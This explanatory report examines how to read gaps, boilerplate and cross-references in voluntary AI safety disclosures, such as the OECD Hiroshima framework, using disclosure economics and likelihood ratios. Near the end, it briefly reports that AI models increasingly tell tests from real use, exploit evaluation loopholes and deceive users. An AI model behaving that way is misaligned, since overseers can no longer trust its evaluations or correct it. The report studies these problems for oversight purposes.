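# What missing, generic and cross-referenced answers reveal in voluntary AI safety reporting

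## How safety reporting works and the ways an answer can be missing

In AI safety reporting, companies that build or use artificial intelligence tell outsiders how they test their systems, which risks they have found and what they do about those risks. Governments, academics and nonprofits collect this information through questionnaires, codes of practice and scored indices. Often a company skips a question, writes "not applicable", gives a paragraph general enough to fit any competitor, or pastes in a link. Readers then have to judge whether the company doesn't do the thing in question, or whether there is another explanation, such as a lawyer's doubts or a misunderstanding of what the organiser wanted.

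What a missing answer means depends largely on whether the company had to answer. In a voluntary reporting regime, an organiser asks companies to answer set questions or publish set documents, but no law requires them to, so a blank answer may break no rule. Under a comply-or-explain rule, which is common in corporate governance codes, a company must either follow a provision or explain publicly why it does not. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires companies to answer, so a blank answer can be illegal, and an authority can demand the missing information.

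Real regimes mix these forms. The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Developers may instead show compliance by other appropriate means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to request information, access models or recall them a year later.

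### Four reporting schemes

Three schemes that cover AI, and one older scheme that covers climate, have put enough answers in public for researchers to study the gaps.

The Hiroshima reporting framework is a voluntary questionnaire on the code of conduct that the G7 group of large economies wrote for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the framework and publishes every report. It received 25 reports in 2025.

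The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic project that scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products.) A developer that describes a poor practice can therefore score higher than one that doesn't disclose a good one.

The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, asks experts to grade AI companies using public documents and a company survey. The graders also look for gaps in the documents. In *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), they credited five large developers with fuller safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. They also criticized these frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds,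 truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a nonprofit that sends companies a yearly questionnaire about their emissions and climate risks and scores the replies. It has done this since the early 2000s, so its record of refusals, partial answers and late answers is much longer than any in AI.

### The rules of the Hiroshima framework

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework takes its name from the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. By the end of that year the G7 had adopted the code of conduct, a list of 11 actions, and in March 2024 its ministers committed to monitoring how organisations apply it. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the OECD built the questionnaire at the ministers' request and launched it at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Twenty organisations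 from 10 countries had tested a draft over the summer of 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections. Eight questions deal with identifying risks, eight with managing them and with information security, five with transparency, eight with governance and incidents, two with labelling AI-generated content, four with safety research and four with benefits to society. Most are open-ended, and many contain several questions at once. One item, with a single box for the reply, asks whether the company uses risk metrics and with what caveats, whether a diverse set of outsiders can report vulnerabilities and incidents to it, and whether it has incentives for people who disclose such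 problems responsibly. A company can fill the box and still leave one of these parts unanswered. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the whole exercise takes three to four hours, which works out to roughly five to six minutes a question.

According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a participating organisation must answer every question, attest that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that every question has an answer and that the links open. They do not assess the substance, and the OECD now warns readers that it does not review, screen or verify submissions before publishing them. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list for missing the yearly deadline or ignoring a request for more material.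 It may also do so after a finding that the organisation gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its own report. Such a finding would presumably start with an outsider, since nobody at the OECD examines the substance beforehand.

Companies must also keep confidential and proprietary information out of their reports. This rule conflicts with the others when a company's practice is secret, because the company must answer the question but may not disclose the practice.

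Together, these rules stop companies from leaving a question blank, but they don't remove the reasons for wanting to. A company with nothing to say, or nothing it is willing to say, can publicly answer "no", write "not applicable", offer some general sentences or insert a link, and any of these will pass the check. Bogen and colleagues, who studied the first 24 reports, found many replies of each kind. Several organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable", about a third relied on references to their own earlier answers, and a third made extensive use of links to outside pages. Nobody ran the same questionnaire with blanks allowed, so we can only guess how many of these replies stand in for blanks. The optional comment boxes give a small hint. The first one in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has "No answer provided" under it.

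A company that answers by cross-reference is not necessarily withholding information. One question asked whether companies use independent outside expertise and whether third parties can report risks to them. OpenAI answered "Yes" and referred the reader to its reply about testing. That reply describes outside testers at length but mentions third-party reports only in a closing line about the company's bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. A strict reader would score the half of the question about third-party reports as nearly empty, although OpenAI describes its reporting channels more fully under a different question in the same document.

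### What version 2.0 changed

Some of the vagueness came from the form. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations. Some companies did not know whether to write about particular models or company-wide policy, or whether to answer as a developer or a deployer (an organisation that puts a system to use). The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* notes that participants asked for structured answers, a shared glossary and separate tracks for different roles.

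They got much of this on 28 May 2026, when the OECD launched version 2.0. OECD (2026) lists the main changes as a simpler and more structured form, questions about newer technology such as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and a distinction between model developers, application developers and deployers. A company now begins by stating its role, and the form shows which roles the OECD recommends each question for. Several questions combine tick boxes with free text.

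Knowing each organisation's role lets a researcher choose the right denominator. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* covers 31 reports under the new version. Of those organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. That is 65% of all 31 reporters, but 77% of those to which the question applies. The five organisations without agents have no omission to explain, while the six that have agents and report no such practice are worth a follow-up question.

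The new form also changes what the same words mean from one question to the next, as the text of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* makes plain:

- On programmes that reward people for disclosing risks, companies have no "none" box to tick, only "not applicable", and in the follow-up field the OECD tells those without a programme to write exactly that. Here "not applicable" covers a plain "no".
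- On ways to receive and share incident reports, "No" and "Not applicable" are separate boxes, so the latter ought to mean that the question does not fit.
- On risk management at each stage of a system's life, companies may leave blank the stages that do not apply to them. A blank there is simply a correct answer.
- On thresholds for unreasonable risk, a company without formal thresholds may describe its policies and decision criteria instead. That is a considerate instruction for small firms, and it also lets a company without thresholds fill the space with prose.

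The question on how a company finds vulnerabilities and misuse has tick boxes for 17 practices, and an unticked box could mean either that the company lacks the practice or that it skimmed the list. Comparing answers across years is also awkward. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cautions in its guide for new participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), that version 2.0 keeps the seven sections but changes some of the questions. If a company's 2025 answer has no counterpart in 2026, the first thing to check is whether the OECD still asks the question.

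### Kinds of gap

Six kinds of gap cover nearly everything that turns up in these schemes:

- *Nonparticipation*: an organiser asks a company to report and the company submits nothing at all. Survey researchers call this unit nonresponse.
- *Blank answer*: a participating company leaves a particular question unanswered, which survey researchers call item nonresponse.
- *Stated omission*: the company gives a reason in place of content, such as "not applicable", "not known" or "confidential".
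- *Boilerplate*: the text is so general that another company could publish it unchanged.
- *Cross-reference*: the answer points to another answer, document or web page.
- *Dropped or late answer*: the company disclosed something in an earlier round and no longer does, or discloses it after the date on which it was due.

Software can count blanks and the words "not applicable", but recognising boilerplate takes a reader. Someone also has to follow a cross-reference before calling it a gap, because the document it points to may answer the question fully. Finding dropped answers requires comparing reports from more than one year.

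### Why companies leave gaps

An answer may be missing because the company doesn't have the practice in question, which is the cause that worries regulators. Bogen and colleagues noticed that smaller developers wrote in detail about risk assessment and testing but gave little detail about governance. They suggested that these developers might have less mature processes or limited resources, but the reports alone are not enough to tell which explanation applies.

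A company may also lack the information. Firms that build niche applications on another company's model often cannot see how the supplier handled its training data. A large model developer that sells in Europe has less of an excuse. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a mapping by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 refer to requirements that the EU rules also cover. Only 58% of those questions, or a little under half the form, show strong or partial alignment. A developer subject to the EU rules should already hold much of the material for those aligned questions.

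Sometimes a question marked "not applicable" really is irrelevant to the company. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked multiple sections that way because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Calling an answer confidential, by contrast, implies that there is something to withhold. In survey responses published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a company that was asked for the names, missions and sizes of its technical safety teams replied that this was confidential. Readers learn almost nothing from such a reply about how large the teams are.

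Companies that are cautious about legal risk tend to give vague answers more than they leave answers blank. Under the Hiroshima rules, an organisation can lose its listing if its conduct departs from its report. Writing "two executives must approve every release" exposes a company to that risk far more than writing "we take a rigorous approach to release decisions". A careful lawyer will therefore remove the first statement and keep the second, even if the first is true.

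The last causes are time and misunderstanding. Small firms may not have the staff time for a long form. Large ones have already published policies and system cards (the documents that developers issue with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards), and linking to them is quicker than writing the same thing again. A company that misunderstands the form and answers only as a deployer will leave out what it does as a developer, without intending to hide anything.

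### Weighing a gap with the likelihood ratio

All these causes except the first can lead a company that has the practice to leave a gap. So how informative a gap is depends on how much more often companies without the practice leave it than companies with the practice do. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the share of companies without the practice that leave the gap divided by the share of companies with the practice that leave it.

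An invented example shows how it works. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company has a process for handling AI incidents, and believes beforehand that the chances are even, which is to say odds of 1:1. Among companies without a process, 40% leave the question blank. Among companies with one, 10% do. The likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 10, or 4. The rule for updating is

odds after seeing the gap = odds before × likelihood ratio

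so the odds of "no process" move from 1:1 to 4:1, and the probability from 50% to 80%. Counting heads gives the same result. Of 100 companies without a process, 40 leave a blank, and of 100 companies with one, 10 do. That makes 50 blanks, 40 of them from companies without a process.

Now suppose that companies with a process are more reluctant to disclose it, and 30% of them leave the question blank. The rate among companies without one is still 40%, so the ratio falls to 40 divided by 30, about 1.33, and a blank raises the probability of "no process" to only 57%. The regulator now learns very little from a blank, entirely because companies with a process leave the question blank more often.

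The prior odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio. If the regulator has good grounds to think that only one company in ten lacks an incident process, the odds that a given company lacks one are 1:9 before the regulator sees its answer. A blank with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises those odds to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. That is roughly triple the original probability, but the company still probably has a process.

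A filled box can be read in the same way. In the original example, 60% of companies without a process write something in it, against 90% of companies with one, so seeing any answer lowers the probability of "no process" only from 50% to 40%. Where an organiser requires text in every box, as the OECD did in version 1, a filled box gives no reassurance, because everyone writes something. The reader has to work out separate ratios for "not applicable", boilerplate and links.

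In practice, the regulator does not start with figures like 40% and 10%. To estimate them, a researcher has to find out from another source, such as an inspection, an audit or a later mandatory disclosure, which companies have the practice, and then check which of them had left the gap.

Blanks in the same report are often not independent, so multiplying their likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence. Two independent blanks with a ratio of 4 each would have a combined ratio of 16, which turns even odds into a probability of 94%. But if a legal department has told staff to leave out anything about incidents, ten blanks on that subject result from one decision and should count as one blank.

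## When silence should be read as bad news: theory and experiments

To work out a likelihood ratio for a blank answer, a regulator has to know how often companies that have the practice leave the answer blank. In one well-known economic model they never do, because every company with anything good to show discloses it, so a regulator can assume the worst about a company that stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling, and it is the strongest argument for treating a blank as an admission. But the model rests on several assumptions, and what a reader can conclude from a blank depends on which of them fail.

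### How unravelling works

Imagine a large number of companies whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Quality can be anything readers care about, such as how well a company controls some risk. Each company knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. Readers can't see quality for themselves, so they credit a company with whatever it proves and a silent company with the average quality of all the silent ones. Every company wants as much credit as it can get.

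Suppose no company has disclosed anything yet, so readers credit each one with the average, 0.5. A company at 0.8 loses 0.3 by staying silent, so it proves its number, as does every other company above 0.5. Readers can now infer that the silent companies lie between 0 and 0.5, and they credit them with 0.25. A company at 0.4, which benefited from silence when it was credited with 0.5, now loses 0.15 by it. It discloses, along with every other company above 0.25, and the credit for silence falls to 0.125. The credit halves again with each round. After ten rounds it is about 0.0005, and almost every company has disclosed.

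A shorter argument gives the same result. Suppose all companies below some quality t stay silent. Readers assume their quality is t/2, the group's average. But a company just below t could prove a quality of almost t, nearly twice what readers assume, so it would disclose. The same holds for every t above 0. Companies that can follow this argument disclose straight away, without waiting for the rounds to play out.

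The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published the result in 1981 (Jin, *Competition and disclosure incentives*). If it held everywhere, voluntary reporting schemes would need no enforcement, and readers would need no guidance on interpreting blank answers.

The case for reading silence as bad news rests mainly on four conditions. Companies must be able to prove what they claim, disclosure must be free, readers must know that the company holds the information, and readers must be sceptical enough to think through what silence implies. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research, adds several more. For example, quality must have a single dimension, readers must know how quality varies across the industry, and customers must be willing to pay something for any improvement.

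Readers can treat silence as bad news only if companies must prove what they disclose. If a company at 0.1 can announce that it is at 0.9, so can every other company, and readers will ignore all such announcements. Companies then gain nothing by disclosing, so readers can't learn anything from their silence. Certificates don't solve the problem unless the certifier checks. Dranove and Jin describe research by Benjamin Edelman on websites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which issued its seals without much verification. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, so readers would have been wrong to treat a missing seal as a warning.

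### When disclosure costs something

Now suppose that disclosing costs a company an amount c, on the same scale as quality. The cost could be staff time, an auditor's fee, a greater risk of lawsuits or a method that competitors can copy. A company of quality q ends up with q − c if it discloses. The company right at the threshold t doesn't care either way, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.1, companies with quality below 0.2 stay silent, and readers credit them with 0.1. If it costs 0.25, half of all companies stay silent, and their average quality is 0.25, compared with 0.75 for those that disclose. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses, so silence carries no information. Boyan Jovanovic published a model of this type in 1982, and Robert Verrecchia published another in 1983.

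A disclosure cost that is the same for every company weakens the inference from silence without reversing it. Every silent company is still worse than every company that discloses, but the regulator can conclude only that a silent company is below 2c. In the simple model, it could conclude that the company was at the very bottom.

Whether a company discloses depends on the cost of disclosing relative to the reward. If readers react only a tenth as strongly to what they learn, a given cost counts ten times as much. A cost of 0.03, which would normally keep companies below 0.06 silent, then keeps everyone below 0.6 silent. Readers are often inattentive. Dranove and Jin report an estimate that the publication of health plan ratings led only 0.7% of retired US federal employees and other annuitants to change their plan. The published scores were worth an average of $1.11 per person in that sample.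 A company that expects such a small response may not bother to answer a long questionnaire, even if its answers would be excellent.

Costs also differ between companies, which changes the picture more. Suppose half of all companies can disclose for free and the other half face a cost of 0.4, and readers can't tell which is which. Solving the same kind of equation, readers credit a silent company with a quality of about 0.28. Companies that can disclose for free do so if their quality is above 0.28, and companies that face the cost do so only above 0.68. So a company at 0.3 with no cost discloses, while a company at 0.65 that faces the cost stays silent. Silent companies are still worse on average, but a particular silent company may be better than one that discloses.

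In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) develop a general theory in which each company privately knows its own cost of disclosure and outsiders can only guess at it. They estimated the model on earnings forecasts that managers had chosen to publish. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which a model with one fixed cost would rule out, and the estimated costs were high on average and varied a lot between companies. Because this evidence comes from financial disclosure, where investors react within minutes, it doesn't show how large the costs are for AI safety reports. It does suggest that a regulator who assumes one cost for a whole industry will misjudge some companies.

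Bertomeu and colleagues also show that, contrary to a common belief, a cost of disclosure does not always stop unravelling. Suppose disclosing costs each company a fifth of its quality instead of a flat amount. At any threshold t, a company that discloses keeps 0.8t, while silence earns t/2. Disclosing is always better, so unravelling is complete despite the cost. If the cost is three fifths of quality, though, everyone can stay silent without anyone having a reason to disclose, because even the best company would keep only 0.4 by disclosing and gets 0.5 by staying silent. This second case matters for secrets that become more valuable the better they are, as some AI safeguards do.

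### When readers don't know whether the company has the information

Companies may also stay silent, even when disclosure costs nothing, because they have nothing to disclose. They never ran the test, or they ran it and couldn't interpret the result. Ronald Dye modelled this in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended the model in 1988. In this model disclosure is again free, but only a share p of companies hold the information, and the others can't prove that they lack it. Companies with poor results can then hide among the companies with no results.

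To find the threshold, take 1 as the whole population. The companies without information make up 1 − p of it, and their average quality is 0.5. The companies that have information and hide it make up p·t, and their average quality is t/2. Readers credit a silent company with the average of the two groups together. A company at the threshold is indifferent when that average equals t, and rearranging gives

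p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

The share of silent companies that are hiding something then comes out as 1 − √(1 − p).

| Share of companies that hold the information (p) | Quality below which they hide it (t) | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.47 | 89% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
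| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A blank answer is therefore worse news when more companies measure the thing being asked about. If only half the industry measures it, seven in ten silent companies have no result to hide. If nine in ten measure it, about two thirds of the silent ones are withholding a result they don't like. The likelihood ratio rises too. A company below the disclosure threshold is always silent, while a company above it is silent only if it has no information, so silence is 1/(1 − p) times as likely from a company below the threshold, where p is the share of companies that measure. That ratio is 2 when half of companies measure and 10 when nine in ten do.

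This is why the first question should be whether a company ran the test, and the second what it found. Suppose 100 companies each have a 50% chance of having run it (p = 50%). About 71 say nothing, and readers estimate the quality of each at 0.41. Now suppose a regulator asks every company whether it ran the test, and can trust the answers. Of the 71, about 21 ran it and 50 didn't. The average quality of the 21 is about 0.21, and the average of the 50 is still 0.5. The answers separate companies that are withholding results from companies that have none to report.

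The model assumes that a company's quality is unrelated to whether the company measures it, which is doubtful in safety. A company that has never looked for a problem may well be worse at preventing it, in which case "we didn't test" is itself bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues allow for this by letting the chance of holding information depend on quality. A regulator who uses this approach has to justify the link separately, because the calculation assumes it.

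### Companies that choose not to find out

A company often decides for itself whether to gather the information. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish everything it found. They credit the argument to Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite (1985) and to Steven Shavell (1994).

Suppose again that results are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If readers can see whether a company tested, a company that tests will have to reveal its result, good or bad, and will earn 0.5 on average. A company that openly didn't test also earns 0.5, so a company that cares only about its reputation won't test if testing costs anything. Testing is more attractive when readers can't see who tested, because a company can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. If half of companies test, one that tests earns about 0.59 on average, against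 0.41 for one that doesn't. So secrecy about testing encourages testing but also makes silence hard to read. A rule that exposes bad results therefore needs to be paired with a requirement to test, or at least a penalty for not testing.

Testing can also be partial. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) models a company that picks its test in secret and then decides what to show. In this model, readers do best when they give credit only for conclusive good news. If they also credited half-convincing evidence, companies would design tests to produce only that. Refusing that credit gives the company a reason to find out the full truth, which it then reveals.

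A company can also test many times and report the best attempt. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a sender who runs one test in the open and may then run others in private, which readers learn about only if the sender reveals the outcome. If a model passes a safety test only one time in ten and the developer runs the test ten times, there is a 65% chance of at least one pass to publish. The published answer then looks complete but omits the number of attempts, which few readers think to ask about.

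Outside testers don't necessarily close the gap. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) studies a certifier that sells tests for profit. The certifier earns most when only some sellers buy a test and the rest remain uninformed, as in Dye's model. A regulator who wanted the market to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would take it, which would start unravelling and give the market more information in total. A scheme for evaluating AI models faces a similar choice between a demanding test that few developers would take and a rougher one that would make those who didn't take it stand out.

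### Do readers draw the inference?

Even when disclosure is free and verifiable, unravelling happens only if readers think less of companies that stay silent. Suppose half of readers are credulous and assume a silent company scores 0.5, the industry average, while the other half work out the true average of the silent group. Companies that score below 0.33 then stay silent, and readers on average assume they score 0.33, although their true average is about 0.17. If all readers are credulous, companies that score below 0.5 stay silent.

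Credulous customers give companies a reason to stay silent, so unravelling stops early. The silent companies are still the worst ones, though, and a regulator who isn't credulous can draw that conclusion even if the customers don't. By contrast, when some companies are silent because they are uninformed, a sceptical regulator gains nothing by being stricter, because many of the silent companies really have nothing to report.

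Laboratory evidence suggests that people are often too trusting when information is withheld. In Jin, Luca and Martin's (2021) *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, pairs of people played a game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information and a receiver then acted on what they saw. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on what they thought receivers would do, and on average they were right. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

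The finding about feedback seems important for safety reporting. A player in a laboratory can learn within an afternoon that silence usually hides a low number, but a reader of corporate safety reports hardly ever finds out what was behind a blank, and might go on giving companies the benefit of the doubt for years. But a game played for small sums with strangers leaves out much that a professional reader would bring, such as a memory of which companies have misled people before. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the general public than about a regulator's staff.

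#### Salad dressing and restaurants

Salad dressing is a good test case because manufacturers can easily measure its fat content and print it on the bottle. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after a US law required nutrition labels on most foods. Before the law, every low-fat dressing carried a label, but most higher-fat dressings didn't. A shopper who treated a missing label as a sign of high fat would nearly always have been right.

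But the unlabelled dressings also varied widely in fat content. If unravelling had been complete, makers of the moderately fatty ones would have labelled them so that shoppers didn't assume they were among the fattiest. When the law made labels mandatory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly, so at least some shoppers learned something from the labels that they hadn't inferred from their absence. The makers almost certainly knew the fat content and could print it cheaply, so the most likely reason unravelling was incomplete is that some shoppers didn't draw the inference. A missing label was strong evidence that a dressing wasn't low-fat, but weak evidence of how much fat it had.

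Restaurants in Los Angeles County came closer to the model. From 1998 health inspectors gave restaurants a grade card, which some cities in the county required them to post and others let them choose whether to post. Jin reports that her study with Phillip Leslie found that hygiene improved substantially under both rules, and that the difference between them was too small to matter economically. Customers presumably knew that every inspected restaurant had a card, so a restaurant without one in the window had no innocent explanation. The "do they measure it?" question is meant to create the same situation. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants already had inspection reports before the regulation but did not usually show them.

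#### Health plans

The longest record comes from health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which are US health plans that mostly pay only for care from their own network of doctors. From 1991 the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a nonprofit, offered them voluntary accreditation, which cost $10,000 in fees and $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation. Jin found that 36% of HMOs, covering 69% of HMO patients, had applied by the end of 1998. NCQA also invited all licensed plans to have standard measures of their care published, without charging them to participate, but only about 30% took part each year from 1996 to 1998.

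Jin used data on 901 HMOs from 1991 to 1998 to test whether competition explained the pattern. In its simplest form, unravelling doesn't depend on the number of competitors. Counties with more HMOs saw their first accreditation application sooner and were more likely to have at least one applicant, but a smaller proportion of their HMOs applied. Jin's explanation is that plans used disclosure to differentiate themselves, with some advertising their quality while others stayed silent and competed on something else. She warns against reading the correlation with competition as causal, but it gives one more reason why a silent company in a crowded market need not have the lowest quality.

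Some silent plans had NCQA measure them and then refused to let it publish the results under their names. In *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure* (2002), McCormick, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues tracked which plans stopped publishing their scores. Of 329 plans that published in 1997, 161 withdrew the next year. Of 292 that published in 1998, 67 withdrew. Just over half of the plans that withdrew still sent their scores to NCQA, so neither not knowing their scores nor the cost of collecting data can explain why those plans stopped publishing.

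Lower-quality plans were also more likely to withdraw. On nine separate measures of care, plans in the bottom third were between 1.6 and 2.7 times as likely to withdraw as plans in the top third in the first group, and between 2.2 and 7.0 times as likely in the second. These likelihood ratios come from actual withdrawals, and most of them are modest. If a plan is equally likely to be in the top or the bottom third, a ratio of 2 means that its withdrawal raises the probability of the bottom third from 50% to 67%. That is a reason to look harder at the plan, but far from proof that its care is poor. The ratios were higher in the year when fewer plans withdrew, which fits the theory that silence is stronger evidence of bad news when there are fewer innocent reasons for it. McCormick and colleagues had to use the previous year's scores in place of the missing ones, and they think this may have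 made the link look weaker than it was.

Good plans could also have a reason to withhold their scores. Jung, in *Incentives for voluntary disclosure of quality information in HMO markets*, points out that a plan known for excellent care may attract the people who need the most care, and they cost the most to insure. Dranove and Jin cite a study by Jin and Alan Sorensen in which plans that allowed publication were better on average than plans that didn't, but the two groups overlapped in quality. For voluntary disclosure in general, it is probably most realistic to expect that those who stay silent are worse on average, with a lot of overlap.

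#### Business schools

Institutions with strong reputations are the clearest exception to the rule that silence is bad news. In *Strategic disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2015) looked at which rankings 240 MBA programs displayed on their websites. The top schools were the least likely to display their rankings and mid-ranked schools were the most likely, so a reader who marked schools down for a missing ranking would have penalized the top schools most often. Economists call the top schools' silence countersignalling. A famous school gains little from a boast that a middling school would also make, and may look insecure for making it.

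Schools that did poorly in the *U.S. News* ranking were also more likely to display a certification from the Princeton Review, a test preparation and college guide company. Weak performers have a reason to offer a substitute, so what an organisation shows in place of a missing item can be more informative than the absence.

*In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (Poets&Quants, 2026) describes data collected by a researcher named Moos. The data suggest that appearing in a ranking can bring a school more scrutiny, and that prospective students can read a school's absence as neutral. If readers of AI safety reports behave like these students, a lower-status company has little to lose by not reporting.

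### What this means for AI safety claims

AI developers make many different kinds of safety claim, and the conditions for unravelling hold for some of them much better than for others.

Questions about whether a procedure exists come closest to the simple model. Examples are whether the company has a process for handling incidents and whether anyone outside the product team can stop a release. Management knows the answer, so p is close to 1. Answering yes takes a few minutes, and an inspector could check the answer later. If a company leaves such a question blank but answers the ones around it, the most likely explanation is that the answer is no. The six organisations that told the OECD they build or deploy AI agents but reported no specific practice for identifying the risks are in roughly this position.

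Two things weaken even this inference. The employee who fills in the form may not know what another department does, even though the company as a whole has that information. And nobody routinely checks the answers in the Hiroshima framework, so a company can falsely answer yes with little risk of being caught. A company that says nothing may be more scrupulous than one that says yes. The verification condition therefore fails, which makes both filled and blank boxes less reliable.

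Security measures and safeguards against misuse are different, because disclosing them can do harm. A developer that describes in detail how its systems detect someone trying to build a weapon also tells that person what to avoid. The better the safeguard, the more there may be to lose by revealing it, much as in the case where disclosure took away three fifths of a company's quality and every company could comfortably stay silent. A regulator should expect weak and strong companies alike to say little about these details, and shouldn't conclude much from their silence. But stating that a safeguard exists, or that an outside team tried to break it last spring, reveals very little, so silence on those points is harder to excuse.

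How to interpret a missing result from a dangerous-capability test depends mostly on p, the probability that the developer ran the test. Such a test might check whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Readers of a system card often can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and disliked the result. A safety framework helps because it is a promise made in advance. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. If a company's framework promises a test and its system card has no result for it, the company either broke its promise or is withholding something, and either is worth asking about. Without a framework, a missing result is much weaker evidence of what the test would have shown, though a regulator might fairly worry about a developer that has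 no plan to test.

A developer can also run a test and still not know the answer. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish between test settings and real use, and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer with a clean result may therefore know less than it thinks, and an outsider who repeats the test could get the same misleading result. Perhaps almost no company has a good answer to a question like "will this model behave the same way when nobody is watching?" A blank there is very weak evidence against a particular company, and a confident one-line assurance deserves more suspicion than a blank.

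Some facts are unwelcome to a whole industry, so even a company that compares well with its competitors may not disclose them. USDA, the US agriculture department, notes that a cigarette brand that advertises less tar reminds smokers that all cigarettes contain tar. Milgrom and John Roberts similarly argued in 1986 that a manufacturer might not mention that its cigarettes are less addictive than others, because the claim could reduce demand for all cigarettes. If an AI developer reports that its models deceive users less often than its competitors' models do, it also tells customers that models deceive users. If every company is silent about a risk like this, readers can't use the silence to tell the companies apart, though they may well wonder about the industry.

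Annual reporting gives good performers another reason to withhold results. Dranove and Jin mention the worry that a company with a high score today may have to explain a lower one later. If a developer publishes an unusually good refusal rate on dangerous requests, readers will judge its next report against that figure, and the next model might be more capable and harder to control. Prudent managers could therefore leave the figure out in a good year, even though they have nothing to hide.

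A small, little-known developer gains the most from proving that it is careful, because readers would otherwise assume it is about average or worse. If it has proof and the resources to assemble it, one would expect to see it. A large developer with famous researchers may feel about a questionnaire the way a top business school feels about its rankings. The business school evidence would suggest reading a blank from the large developer more gently, but only on subjects where outsiders have already seen its work. Countersignalling works because people already have good evidence of the school's quality from elsewhere, and fame for building capable models is not evidence of an incident process.

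## Companies that do not report at all

When a company answers most of a questionnaire but skips the question about incidents, readers can ask why it treated that question differently. A company that ignores the whole questionnaire has made a single decision about every question, so its reasons probably concern the questionnaire as a whole. It may not want outsiders to compare it with its competitors, it may have nobody free to write the answers, or it may think the exercise isn't meant for companies like it.

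A regulator can learn little about any one practice from nonparticipation. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of companies without an incident process ignore a questionnaire, and so do 50% of companies with one. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so a regulator who initially saw a 50% chance that a company had no process would raise it to about 55% after the company ignored the questionnaire. If the questionnaire has 39 questions, all 39 gaps come from one decision, so they count as a single piece of evidence.

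The regulator also needs to know whether anyone invited the company to report. The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index write to a fixed list of companies, so readers can count the refusals. Because the Hiroshima framework is open to any organisation in an eligible country, nobody can draw up a list of refusers. Bogen and colleagues point out that the eligibility rules exclude organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Chinese developers can't report either, because China is not an OECD member and does not formally adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation, so DeepSeek's absence from the OECD's list is no evidence about the company.

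### Refusals and the reasons companies give

The Transparency Index has the best record of who refused and why. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 developers in late April 2025 and asked each for a report covering all 100 indicators. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. All seven were among the 14 developers, out of 19 asked, that had agreed a year earlier. Some of the other seven may no longer have qualified, since the team left out developers that had released no model in 2025.

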